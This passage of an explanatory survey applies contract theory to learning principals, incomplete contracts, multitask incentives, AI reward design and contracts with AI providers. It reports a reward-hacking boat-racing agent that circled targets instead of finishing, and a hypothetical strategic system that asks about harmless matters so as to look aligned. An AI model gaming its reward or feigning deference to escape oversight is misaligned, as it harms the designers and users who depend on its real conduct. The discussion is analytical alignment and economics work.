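| 10 | S^(10/11) | 285,000 |

Reducing the average regret to 0.01 per round takes about a million rounds with two results, and about 10²² rounds with ten.

Ai and colleagues search over the sum of the bonus and the probability of success, because a small change in the bonus can make the agent suddenly switch actions. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent can succeed 20 percent of the time for free or 80 percent of the time at a cost of 0.24. It chooses the costly option once the bonus for success reaches 0.40. Bonuses of 0.39 and 0.40 earn the principal very different profits, 0.12 and 0.48, but their sums are also far apart, at 0.59 and 1.20. A larger bonus never makes success less likely, so two bonuses with nearly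 equal sums must have nearly equal probabilities of success and earn nearly the same profit. The principal can therefore search a fine grid of sums without missing a much higher profit, whereas a similarly fine grid of bonuses could miss one.

The principal doesn't know which bonus produces a given sum, so it finds out by trial and error. For each target sum, it starts with a bonus of 0 and counts each success as 1 and each failure as 0. It lowers the bonus if the bonus plus the latest result is above the target, and raises it otherwise. These adjustments shrink over time. A second procedure divides the rounds among the targets, favoring those that have earned the most and those with few trials.

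With m results, only the m − 1 differences between payments affect the agent's choice, so the grid has about 1/ε^(m − 1) targets. Balancing the two losses as before gives the regret in the table. To prove that this regret is unavoidable, Ai and colleagues construct many possible agents that differ only in the cost of one action. Each difference changes the agent's behavior only within a small region of contracts, so the principal has to test contracts in every region.

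These regrets compare the principal only with the best contract of the same kind. In the example with three actions, the best share earns 0.5 less than the best contract of any form. When results are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this gap is about 0.07 per round, or 71,000 over a million rounds. That is more than the regret of 31,600 from learning a general contract with three results, so a principal with that many rounds should probably learn the general contract. With ten results and the same gap, the average regret would take about 4 trillion rounds to fall below 0.07. A company that grades work in finer categories can write a better contract in principle, but it may never have enough rounds to find it.

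### What makes learning faster

The hardest cases for general contracts involve an agent with an enormous number of actions. *Learning Optimal Contracts* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for agents with only a few. The method offers the same contract many times to estimate how often each result occurs, and treats actions that lead to similar result frequencies as one. It then searches for the boundaries between contracts where the agent switches actions, and restarts whenever it finds a new action. With n actions, its regret is at most of order mⁿS^(4/5).

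This rate is better in the long run, but with ten results and two actions, the bound falls below the general one only after about 10¹⁸ rounds. For a million rounds, it is about 6.3 million, which is more than the principal could possibly lose. Bacchiocchi and colleagues also show that some cap on payments is necessary. Without one, the best contract may pay a huge amount for a rare result, and no fixed number of rounds is enough to find it.

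Knowing more about the agent's actions helps much more. Poiani and colleagues study an agent that either works or shirks, where the principal knows the odds of each result under both actions but not the agent's cost. The contract affects the agent's choice only through how much more the agent expects to earn by working than by shirking. The principal can calculate the cheapest contract that creates any given difference, so it has only one number to learn. The regret is of order S^(2/3) for any number of results, even if the agents' costs follow no pattern.

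If every agent has the same cost, the regret falls to about √S, or 1,000 for a million rounds. The principal offers some extra pay for working, infers from the results whether the agent worked, and uses that to halve the range of possible costs. After enough repetitions, it settles on a contract that pays slightly more than the estimated cost requires.

Learning can also be easier when outcome distributions are regular. Poiani and colleagues cite a method for problems in which costlier actions make better results more likely, with diminishing returns. Its regret grows with S^(20/21) regardless of the number of possible results, and that exponent is lower than the general one only when there are more than 20. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) gives a method for identical agents whose effort has diminishing returns. It finds a nearly optimal contract without the exponential number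 of rounds that earlier methods needed.

### Inferring what the agent believes

The principal may know an agent's costs but not what the agent expects its actions to achieve. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, study an agent that works through a project in several steps and has a wrong model of how its actions affect the project's state. The principal knows the true probabilities and the agent's costs, and it sees the agent's actions. It starts with a list of models that the agent might have, all equally probable, and repeats the following procedure:

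1. It draws one model from the list at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. Working backwards from the last step, it finds the cheapest payments that would lead an agent with this model to take each action. It uses the agent's supposed model to predict the choice and the true probabilities to work out the cost.
3. It offers the payments for the most profitable actions and watches what the agent does.
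4. It raises the probability of the models that predicted the agent's actions and lowers the probability of the others.

Only the agent's actions reveal its beliefs, because the project develops according to the true probabilities whatever the agent believes.

A mistaken agent can be cheaper to hire than a well-informed one. Suppose a task costs the agent 1, and the agent thinks the task has a 50 percent chance of producing a certain result when the true chance is 10 percent. A bonus of 2 for that result is enough to get the agent to work, but costs the principal only 0.2 on average. The agent expects to break even but loses 0.8 on average. Yılmaz and colleagues found the same pattern in 20 random simulations with five states, three actions and three steps. The principal promised larger payments to an agent with a wrong model than to one with the right model, but paid out less and earned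 more.

They then tested the learning procedure over 200 rounds of the project, again averaging 20 trials. Each list had 300 models, including the agent's own. When the project had three steps, the principal's probabilities converged on the agent's model for all five lists. With only one step, several models sometimes remained plausible, because the agent rarely or never reached the situations where they would have led to different actions.

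The principal did worse when the list left out the agent's model. The closest remaining model had a divergence of only 0.002 from the agent's, compared with 0.36 between the agent's model and the truth. The principal's probabilities no longer settled on one model, although lists with more models close to the agent's still gave lower regret. Small errors about the agent's model sometimes caused a large loss, probably because the cheapest payments leave the agent almost indifferent between two actions.

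Yılmaz and colleagues don't yet have a theoretical guarantee. Their agent also keeps its wrong model for all 200 rounds, whereas a real agent that kept losing money would presumably revise that model or quit. An agent that learns from its earnings needs a different approach. A principal can exploit some such agents by changing the contract over time, but *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) shows that both sides may be better off than under the best fixed contract.

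### Discovering which actions exist

Carroll proved that paying the agent a share of output gives the principal the best guarantee when the agent may have actions the principal doesn't know about, but in his model the principal offers only one contract. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, Liu (2022) considers a principal who hires several agents in turn and sees which action each one takes, including the action's cost and distribution of output.

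In the running example, where the known action produces 100 and costs the agent 25, the worst case for a share of 1/2 is a free action that produces just over 50. Once an agent has taken this action, the principal knows about it, and if the next agent can also take it, the principal can offer that agent nothing and keep about 50. The value of such discoveries depends on how the agents' actions are related, and Liu considers three possible relationships. The table applies Liu's formulas to the running example with two equally important periods.

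| Assumption about the agents' actions | Best first share | Guarantee over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: each agent may have different unknown actions | 0.50 | 50 |
| Advancing: actions stay available, and new ones may appear | 0.55 | 61.1 |
| Constant: every agent has the same actions | 0.46 | 64.7 |

If the actions are independent, the principal learns nothing useful and should offer Carroll's share every time. If they are advancing, a share of output is still best in every period, whatever contracts the principal has used before. The principal should start by offering a larger share than Carroll's, which makes the known action more attractive to the agent. The agent will then switch only to a fairly valuable unknown action, which the principal observes. In the worst case, the first agent produces about 67 at a cost of 7, and the principal keeps 30.6 and can guarantee another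 30.6 from the next agent.

If the available actions stay the same, the principal also learns from what the first agent did not do. If the first agent takes the known action for a share of 1/2, no available action is more attractive to the agent at that share. The principal can then offer the same share again and be sure of 50, instead of the usual guarantee of 25. Repeating a contract is more valuable when the principal keeps more of the output, so the best first share is smaller than Carroll's.

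Under this assumption, a share of output is best in the first period and remains best as long as all the earlier contracts were also shares. It may not be best after another kind of contract. Suppose the known action always produces 100, and the principal has paid the first agent 30 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise. If the agent took the known action, repeating this contract guarantees 70, while switching to a newly calculated share guarantees only 25. The principal still shouldn't begin with such a contract, because it can't count on the first agent to take the known action.

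Liu admits that seeing an action's cost and its whole distribution of output is a strong assumption. This assumption could make sense if each period represents a long stretch of work under one contract. The model also assumes that each agent cares only about its own period.

### When the agent knows that the principal is learning

An agent that expects to be hired again has a reason to mislead the principal. In the running example, the agent would work for any share of at least 0.25. If it refuses to work for less than 0.6, a principal who tests different shares will conclude that 0.6 is the best one and keep paying it. The agent then nets 35 per round, and the principal gets 40 instead of 75. The principal's measured regret would still be low, since no other fixed share would have done better against the behavior the principal observed. An agent that returns each round could just as easily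 mislead a principal using the fast search that Poiani and colleagues designed for a fixed cost.

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. In the classic case, a Soviet factory that beat its target one year got a higher target the next, which gave its managers a reason to hide how much it could produce.

The earlier example of a buyer offering a supplier a menu shows how costly the problem can be. The supplier's cost per unit is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the best one-period menu (24 for 8 units or 16 for 4 units) earns the buyer 20 on average. Suppose they trade twice, the supplier's cost stays the same, and the buyer can't commit to the second period's terms. If the supplier's first choice reveals its cost, the buyer will pay only that cost in the second period, ordering 8 units for 16 from a low-cost supplier or 6 units for 24 from a high-cost one.

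A low-cost supplier that honestly chooses the larger order makes 8 in the first period and nothing in the second. If it takes the smaller order instead, it makes 8 in the first period and 12 in the second, because the buyer thinks its cost is 4. It will therefore hide its low cost. The buyer could make honesty worthwhile by paying 12 more for the larger order, or 36 in all. But a high-cost supplier would then also take the larger order, make 4, and refuse to deal in the second period.

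To tell the two suppliers apart, the buyer has to make the orders more different. The best way is to offer 36 for 9 units or 12 for 3 units. The buyer then earns 13.5 in the first period and an average of 25 in the second. The next table compares this with the alternatives.

| What the buyer does | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 6 units for 24 from either supplier, then offers the one-period menu | 18 | 20 | 38 |
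| Offers the more extreme menu and learns the cost | 13.5 | 25 | 38.5 |
| Commits to offering the one-period menu twice | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Offers the one-period menu to a new supplier each time | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The buyer is better off promising in advance not to use what it learns, because the supplier then no longer loses anything by revealing its cost. But the promise may be hard to keep, as with the one-period menu, because the buyer would like to order more once a supplier has chosen the smaller order.

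The buyer can avoid the problem without making a promise by using a new supplier each time, as in the model of Zhu and colleagues. It can still learn how common each cost is, but it can't use what it has learned about a particular supplier. Competition among buyers can also help, since a supplier that hides its low cost may miss better offers from other buyers.

If two suppliers have the same unknown cost, the buyer can do better still by basing each one's second-period terms only on the other's first-period choice, so neither can improve its own terms by hiding its cost. The buyer earns 20 per supplier in the first period and 25 in the second, or 45 in total, unless the suppliers agree to hide their costs.

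## Instructions that cannot cover every case

The buyer and supplier in the previous section cared only about the number of units and the price, which they could describe in advance. Most work is harder to describe. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but its terms include neither exception. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what should happen in every possible situation.

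### Why contracts have gaps

People don't foresee everything, and even an event they foresee may not be worth a clause. Suppose a lawyer charges 500 to write a clause for a situation that arises once in a thousand contracts. If the clause would prevent a loss of 100,000 in that situation, it saves 100 on average, which is less than the lawyer's fee, so the parties should leave it out.

A clause is also useless if no court can check the facts it depends on. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) describes a company that hires a researcher to develop a new technology. Nobody can specify the invention in advance, and a judge may be unable to tell afterwards whether it is any good.

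Some gaps in contracts are deliberate. Parties who expect to know more later may leave a term open and renegotiate it, or let a court fill it in. A party may also keep quiet for its own benefit. For example, a supplier with an unreliable machine might avoid proposing a clause about breakdowns because doing so would warn the buyer.

### Paying for obedience within limits

Simon (1951) compared, in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, two ways to buy work before anyone knows exactly what it will be. A sales contract fixes the action in advance. Under an employment contract, the worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose the action later, within a zone of acceptance. This is like a permitted set with the roles reversed, because the agent sets the limits and the principal chooses within them.

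Suppose an office needs a worker next week. Filing costs the worker 20 in effort and deliveries cost 30. One of these tasks will be worth 100 to the employer and the other 40. Either is equally likely to be the one worth 100, and the employer will find out which on Monday. Cleaning the cellar is always worth 105 but costs the worker 90. The worker accepts any wage that covers the expected cost.

| Contract | Wage | Employer's average payoff |
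|---|---|---|
| Filing, fixed in advance | 20 | 50 |
| Deliveries, fixed in advance | 30 | 40 |
| Employer chooses between filing and deliveries | 25 | 75 |
| Employer chooses among all three tasks | 90 | 15 |

The employer gains 25 by waiting until Monday to choose the task. But an employer with unlimited authority would always order the cellar cleaned, since the wage is the same for every task. The worker expects this and demands a wage of 90, so the employer does better by giving up the right to order that job.

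Fixing the task in advance is better if the employer's needs hardly vary. If the more useful task were worth 72 and the other 68, an employer free to choose later would earn 72 − 25 = 47, while a contract for filing would earn 70 − 20 = 50. The employer who chooses later earns less because they would order deliveries whenever those were worth 4 more than filing, even though deliveries cost the worker 10 more.

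MacLeod (2014) points out in *The Empirical Implications of the Grossman-Hart Model* that Simon's trade-off disappears if the parties can renegotiate freely. Whenever deliveries turned out to be worth more than filing, a worker hired to file would agree to make deliveries instead for an extra payment of between 10 and 60. A worker who had to clean the cellar could offer to give up part of the wage for an easier task. The most valuable task would get done under any contract.

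Bargaining often fails, however, when each side knows only its own costs and benefits. Raith (2021), in *Employment as a Relational Obligation to Work*, bases a model of employment on this problem. If a contractor and a customer can't agree on a price, no work gets done, whereas an employee who can't agree on a change with the employer still does what the employer ordered. Employment therefore wastes less than contracting when the work is nearly always worth doing. In Raith's model, this difference exists even if there is only one task, because a contractor may decline it and an employee may not.

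Raith also finds less reason than Simon did to limit the employer's authority. The contract should usually include any task that is sometimes the best one. An order shows the worker that the employer values the task, so the two can renegotiate a bad order more easily than they can agree on a useful task that the contract excludes. In the office example, the cellar is never the best task, so the contract should still exclude it.

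Economists have disagreed about why employees obey. *Authority inside the firm* (Baudry and Tinel, 2004) describes Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's 1972 argument that an employer has no more authority over an employee than a customer has over a grocer, since the employer and the customer can only take their business elsewhere. Baudry and Tinel answer that a dismissed employee loses access to the employer's equipment, while a grocer who loses a customer keeps the shop. The law also requires employees to follow reasonable orders and to be loyal, and an employer can sometimes recover damages from one who isn't. But employees with rare skills are hard to replace, which gives them some power to refuse. The zone of acceptance therefore depends on each side's alternatives as well as on the contract.

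### Who decides when the contract has no answer

In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart proposed that the important question about an incomplete contract is who has control in the situations it leaves out. They called this residual control and equated it with ownership. The owner of a machine, for example, may use it in any way that no contract, law or custom forbids.

Ownership affects how hard people work before any dispute arises. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences illustrates this with an agent whose effort improves a product that is worth more to the principal than to anyone else. Suppose an effort of a costs the agent a²/2 and makes the product worth 10a to the principal and 6a to another buyer. No court can verify the effort or the value. If the principal owns the product, the agent gets nothing for improving it and makes no effort. If the agent owns it, the two bargain over the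 sale and split the gain equally, so the price is 8a, midway between the two values. The agent then chooses an effort of 8, which creates a surplus of 80 − 32 = 48, compared with a maximum of 50.

Often both parties have to invest. In an example based on MacLeod's model, a client and a builder put efforts x and y into a project, at costs of x²/2 and y²/2. If one party owns all the assets, it takes the whole return, so the other makes no effort. If each owns some, they share the return equally. The table shows the total surplus.

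| Who owns the assets | Project worth 8x + 2y | Project worth 5x + 5y |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 32 | 12.5 |
| Builder | 2 | 12.5 |
| Each owns some | 25.5 | 18.75 |
| Highest possible surplus | 34 | 25 |

The client should have control if its effort matters much more than the other party's, and the two should divide control if their efforts matter equally. MacLeod warns that finding this pattern in firms would not prove the theory, since firms may differ for other reasons. A convincing test would change who owns the assets and measure the effect on profits. One study of Italian firms looked for the underinvestment that such theories predict when workers can bargain for a share of the return. It found no such underinvestment, because firms and unions shared profits only after deducting the cost of the investment.

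Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a theoretical objection that, according to a VoxEU column, led Hart to move away from this theory. They showed that parties who can't describe future events, but can foresee what those events will be worth to them, may be able to write a contract that gets them to reveal the relevant facts later. Such contracts are complicated and rare, so the objection seems to weaken the theory's foundations more than its advice about who should have control.

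Keeping control can also have a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Tirole in which an agent has less reason to study a decision if a well-informed principal may overrule the agent. The principal may gain by staying uninformed, because the agent then knows its work will probably affect the decision.

### Two tasks and one measure

A principal may leave part of an agent's work out of a contract because nobody can measure it, but still pay for the parts that can be measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows why this may be a mistake. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

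Suppose a teacher on a flat salary willingly spends 4 hours a day on tested skills and 4 on untested ones. Let u and v be the changes in these hours. The teacher's cost of changing them is

u²/2 + v²/2 + uv/2.

Because of the last term, more time on one task makes time on the other more tiring. If the school pays a bonus of α for each hour's worth of tested skills, the teacher chooses u and v to maximize αu minus this cost. Setting the derivatives to zero gives u + v/2 = α and v + u/2 = 0, so u = 4α/3 and v = −2α/3. The teacher spends more time on tested skills and less on untested ones.

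An hour on tested skills is worth 3 to the school. The next table shows the value of the teaching minus the cost to the teacher, for two values of an hour on untested skills. The school can adjust the salary to keep the teacher equally well off in every row, so these figures show how the school's payoff changes.

| Bonus | Tested hours | Untested hours | Payoff if an untested hour is worth 5 | Payoff if it is worth 7 |
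|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 4.67 | 3.67 | 32.17 | 39.5 |
| 1 | 5.33 | 3.33 | 32 | 38.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 28 | 32 |

A school that considered only the tested skills would set the bonus at 3, their full value. Tested teaching would double, but in both columns the school would be worse off than with a flat salary. The best bonus is 3 minus half the value of an untested hour. This is 0.5 in the first column and negative in the second, where any bonus does harm. If the two tasks helped each other instead of competing, the best bonus would be higher than 3.

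These numbers are for a school that can measure tested skills perfectly and a teacher who doesn't mind risk. If the tests were noisy and the teacher cautious, the best positive bonus would be even smaller.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an agent who cares only about total hours. The slightest bonus for the measured task then moves all the agent's time to it. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, a flat wage is best. They use this to explain why contracts for remodeling a home seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. A builder in a hurry might neglect quality, which a commercial client can specify and check but a homeowner often can't. Another possible reason they mention is that homeowners often change the design halfway through.

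A further advantage of a flat wage is that such an agent doesn't mind how it divides its time, so it is willing to follow the principal's instructions about it. This helps explain why Simon's employment contract so often comes with a fixed salary. But the argument depends on the agent doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. A flat wage would get nothing from the idle agent in the three-action example.

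The evidence mostly supports the theory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a field experiment in which teachers paid for test scores spent more time preparing students for tests, but there was little sign that they otherwise taught more or better. It also cites a study which found that oil companies tied pay more closely to fuel sales at service stations that repaired cars than at those with a convenience store. Repairs competed with fuel for the operator's attention, while convenience store customers tended to buy fuel as well. So a principal can also use a stronger bonus to keep an agent from neglecting a measured task for a competing one.

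Another remedy is to separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the principal should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and pay a strong bonus only in the first. A school could hire one person to drill students for tests and another to teach them to write.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply these ideas to reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by trial and error. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In 2016, OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle a group of targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

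They argue that such failures are routine and largely unavoidable, for the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers can't anticipate every case, and each additional case takes effort to program. A value that nobody knows how to express as a reward is like a result that no court can verify. The multitask problem also applies. Designers can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but it is hard to reward it for being considerate to other drivers, so a strong reward for speed may make it a worse driver overall.

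Unlike a worker, who has interests before signing a contract, an AI system is trained to pursue what its designer chooses. In principle, the designer and the system could share the same goal. But if the system is trained on a reward that differs from what the designer wants, it may act against the designer's interests, much as a self-interested employee would act against an employer's.

Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives general conditions under which optimizing any fixed but incomplete list of what people value leads to unlimited losses. The main condition is that the things on the list compete for resources with the things left off it. For example, suppose 100 units of a resource are divided between two things, and people's total benefit is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two amounts. An even split gives a benefit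 of 7.8. A system rewarded only for the logarithm of the first amount will keep moving resources to the first thing. When it raises that amount from 99 to 99.99, its reward rises by 0.01 and people's benefit falls from 4.6 to 0. The benefit falls without limit as the second amount approaches zero.

### Can an AI system learn the missing terms?

A person with an equally incomplete contract usually behaves much better than a robot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases either. Law and custom in effect add a term to the contract, because the worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for the damage, losing the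 job or feeling ashamed.

They conclude that AI systems will need a similar ability. A programmed list of norms would not be enough, because norms depend on circumstances. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but perhaps not if the patients consider the vase sacred. They propose that a system should learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and penalize those actions when deciding what to do. This differs from learning one person's preferences, because a community's rules come from how its members respond to one another.

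The proposal requires the robot to predict what people would condemn and to be motivated to avoid it. Motivation may now be the harder part. A current language model, trained on vast amounts of human writing, can easily predict that people would object to a broken vase, but it still needs a reason to act on that prediction. Suppose walking around the vase lowers the robot's reward by 1, and the robot estimates a 10 percent chance that people would condemn breaking it. It will walk around only if the penalty for a condemned action is above 10. With a penalty of 1,000, it would give up 1 unit of reward to avoid any action with more than a 0.1 percent chance of condemnation, and might hardly move. The designer has to choose this penalty, so part of the original problem returns.

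The predictions would also become a measure that the system is trained to satisfy. If the system wrongly predicts that people would accept a harmful action, it has a reason to take that action whenever it helps with the task. Human workers can make the same mistake, but courts and colleagues correct them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether AI systems will need special legal institutions. Communities also disagree, and they have few customs for things that only an AI system can do, such as running thousands of copies of itself.

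Asking people what they want is often safer than predicting it. Suppose the vase is probably worthless, but there is a 10 percent chance that breaking it would lose 50 units of value. Knocking it over has an expected loss of 5, and walking around it loses 1. If asking a question loses 0.5, the robot can ask first and walk around the vase only if it is valuable, for an expected loss of 0.6. A robot that treats its reward function as complete has no reason to ask. The dissertation therefore recommends that designers make systems uncertain about what people want, so that the systems have a reason to seek supervision.

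Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to ask might show whether it is aligned, because a misaligned system loses more when a person overrules it. But they note that a strategic system could ask often about harmless matters and never about important ones.

### Rules and judgment in written directives

Companies now also use ordinary language to tell their models how to behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document that it uses in training. OpenAI first published a similar document, the Model Spec, in 2024 and revised it several times in 2025.

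Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It grants that rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But rules can't cover every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Anthropic also worries that a model might learn the wrong lesson from a narrow rule. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. Anthropic therefore has only a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties.

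OpenAI puts more weight on who has authority. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product and then those from the user. Defaults come last and apply when nobody has given other instructions. OpenAI says it aims to give developers and users as much control as possible within fixed limits. The ranking resembles Grossman and Hart's answer to incomplete contracts, since it settles who decides. Models still have to use a good deal of judgment, because OpenAI wants them to follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

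Simon's zone of acceptance has a close counterpart in Anthropic's document. Claude should treat a business's instructions roughly as an employee treats instructions from a fairly trusted employer, and follow them without a stated reason if there is plausibly a legitimate one. For example, an airline might tell its customer service model not to discuss the weather so that it doesn't seem to be predicting delays. Claude should give an instruction less benefit of the doubt the more harmful it could be.

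A calculation shows why both companies reserve absolute rules for extreme harms. Suppose a model following a rule answers 4 requests in 100 wrongly, a model using judgment answers only 1 in 100 wrongly, and each wrong answer does the same amount of harm. But in 1 request out of 10,000, someone also talks the model using judgment into a serious error. The rule is better only if that error does more than 300 times as much harm as an ordinary wrong answer. This assumes that the model reliably follows the rule, which training does not guarantee.

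### How models fill the gaps in prompts

Users' instructions are usually much shorter than these documents. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied prompts that leave out requirements that matter to users. Models could guess an unstated requirement about 41 percent of the time. But when the developer changed the model or reworded the prompt, performance was twice as likely to get worse if the requirement was unstated, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20 percentage points. A company may therefore think its short prompt works and find out what was missing only when it upgrades the model.

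Yang and colleagues found that adding requirements to a prompt did not reliably help. The models they tested had trouble following many requirements at once, and some requirements competed with others. A longer prompt therefore has drawbacks even when writing it takes no effort.

A model could instead ask about what is missing. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) tested this on programming tasks. Models did much better on incomplete instructions when they asked the user questions, but they had trouble telling which instructions were incomplete. The robot with the vase had an easier problem because it already knew what it was unsure about.

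## Contracts with the firms and people behind AI systems

A company that receives a customer's prompt can send it to a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. Careful wording cannot prevent this, but a better payment scheme might, because the company wants to make a profit. Contract theory therefore applies more directly to the firms and people behind AI than to the models, whose response to rewards is a separate question.

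### A hidden choice of model

Suppose an answer costs a provider 1 cent with its strong model and almost nothing with its cheap one. If the customer pays a fixed price per token, the provider saves nearly a cent each time it uses the cheap model. A customer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the provider switched models or the strong model made a mistake. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this kind of switch model substitution. It is hard to detect because customers can't see the model's parameters or the computers it runs on, and because a provider may switch models for only some requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) develops a test that compares a service's answers with a statistical fingerprint of the model the provider claims to run. The test can also estimate what share of requests goes to another model.

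Charging by the token also gives providers an incentive to produce long answers and overstate token counts. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways, so a provider can report more tokens than its model produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider can do this profitably without arousing suspicion, and that charging by the character removes the incentive to misreport. But a provider that charges by the character still saves money by using a cheaper model.

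Providers can also reduce the amount of computation behind each answer. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, point to a drop in the quality of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code on complex tasks. The tool's creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the drop to two design changes. One let the model decide how long to think, and the other set its default effort to medium. The changes also made the tool faster, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic meant to shortchange users. But they show how easily a provider can change the effort behind a product people already use.

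### Payment as a statistical test

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying the provider according to an automatic evaluation of each answer. Suppose the strong model passes the evaluation 80 percent of the time and the cheap one 60 percent. If the customer pays t cents for a pass and nothing for a failure, using the strong model raises the provider's expected pay by 0.2t cents. When t is 5, this covers the strong model's extra cost of 1 cent. The customer then pays an average of 4 cents per answer, of which 3 are the provider's profit.

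Deciding when to pay is like testing a hypothesis about which model wrote the answer. Let T be the probability that an answer from the strong model earns the payment, and F the probability that one from the cheap model does. If the strong model costs b more, the smallest payment that makes it worth using is b/(T − F), and the average payment is then b/(1 − F/T). In statistical terms, F is the false positive rate and 1 − T is the false negative rate. A customer can therefore keep the largest payment low by choosing the test with the smallest sum of the two error rates, or keep the average payment low by choosing the test with the smallest ratio of F to T.

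These two aims can lead to different contracts. Suppose the evaluation grades each answer as poor, fair or excellent. The strong model's answers are 10 percent poor, 50 percent fair and 40 percent excellent, while the cheap model's are 40 percent poor, 40 percent fair and 20 percent excellent.

| Customer pays for | Payment (cents) | Average payment (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair or excellent answers | 3.33 | 3 |
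| Excellent answers only | 5 | 2 |

The customer may not know what each model costs to run. Saig and colleagues prove that the link to hypothesis tests still holds if the customer knows only an upper limit on how much the provider can save, however many cheaper models there are. They calculated contracts for the Llama models of 2023, using results from two sets of programming problems. Not knowing the costs raised the payment by about 15 percent for both sets. The payment was higher for the easier problems because the models' pass rates on them were closer together.

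### Customers who can leave at any time

Most customers can cancel an AI service at any time, so a contract that works over a fixed period can fail. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) gives two examples. If the customer pays per success but leaves after the first one, the provider gets a single payment whichever model it uses, so it may prefer to keep retrying with a cheaper model. On one set of software bugs, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.2 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.4 times as much. If the customer pays only for a perfect record but leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid.

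Their solution pays the provider a fixed sum if, when the customer leaves, the record is at least as likely to have come from the strong model as from the cheap one. If the strong model passes 80 percent of the time and the cheap one 60 percent, each success multiplies the odds in favor of the cheap model by 0.75, and each failure doubles them. A provider with one failure therefore needs at least three successes to be paid, and one with two failures needs at least five. The sum has to be large enough to make using the strong model worthwhile for the provider, whatever rule the customer uses to decide when to leave.

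### Choosing a model and an effort level

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a provider that secretly chooses a model and the number of tokens it uses. The customer sees only how accurate the results are and pays the provider a share α of their value.

A model's accuracy rises with the tokens it spends, but each extra token helps less than the one before. Sreenivas and Larson write the accuracy after x tokens as M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k measures how fast it gets there. If a token costs c, the provider keeps adding tokens until αMke^(−kx) = c. Let τ = c/(Mk), which is the smallest share at which the first token pays for itself. Then the provider spends ln(α/τ)/k tokens, the accuracy is M(1 − τ/α), and the customer keeps

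(1 − α)M(1 − τ/α).

This is largest at α = √τ, where it equals M(1 − √τ)². The formula matches Carroll's for the share with the best guarantee, if M is the expected output and c/k is the cost of the work. The reasoning differs because this customer knows exactly what the models can do.

When the provider can choose between two models, it usually prefers the cheap one if its share is low and switches to the strong one once its share reaches some threshold. The customer should compare the best share for the cheap model with the best share at or above the threshold, which is often the threshold itself.

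Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to small open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They used six pairings of models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and the same six plus two more on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. They also allowed for the tokens a model uses before it gets any answers right. The table uses their curves for two Llama models on MATH. The 1B model can reach 50 percent accuracy and the 3B model 82 percent. A token costs 0.005 with the smaller model and 0.02 with the larger, on a scale where each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1.

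| Provider's share | Model used | Tokens per question | Accuracy | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1B | 510 | 43% | 37.2 |
| Just under 0.367 | 1B | 690 | 47% | 30.0 |
| 0.367 | 3B | 590 | 70% | 44.6 |
| 0.50 | 3B | 660 | 74% | 36.8 |

The customer's best offer is a share of 0.367, the threshold at which the payoff jumps. The same was true of the tuned contracts for a known agent.

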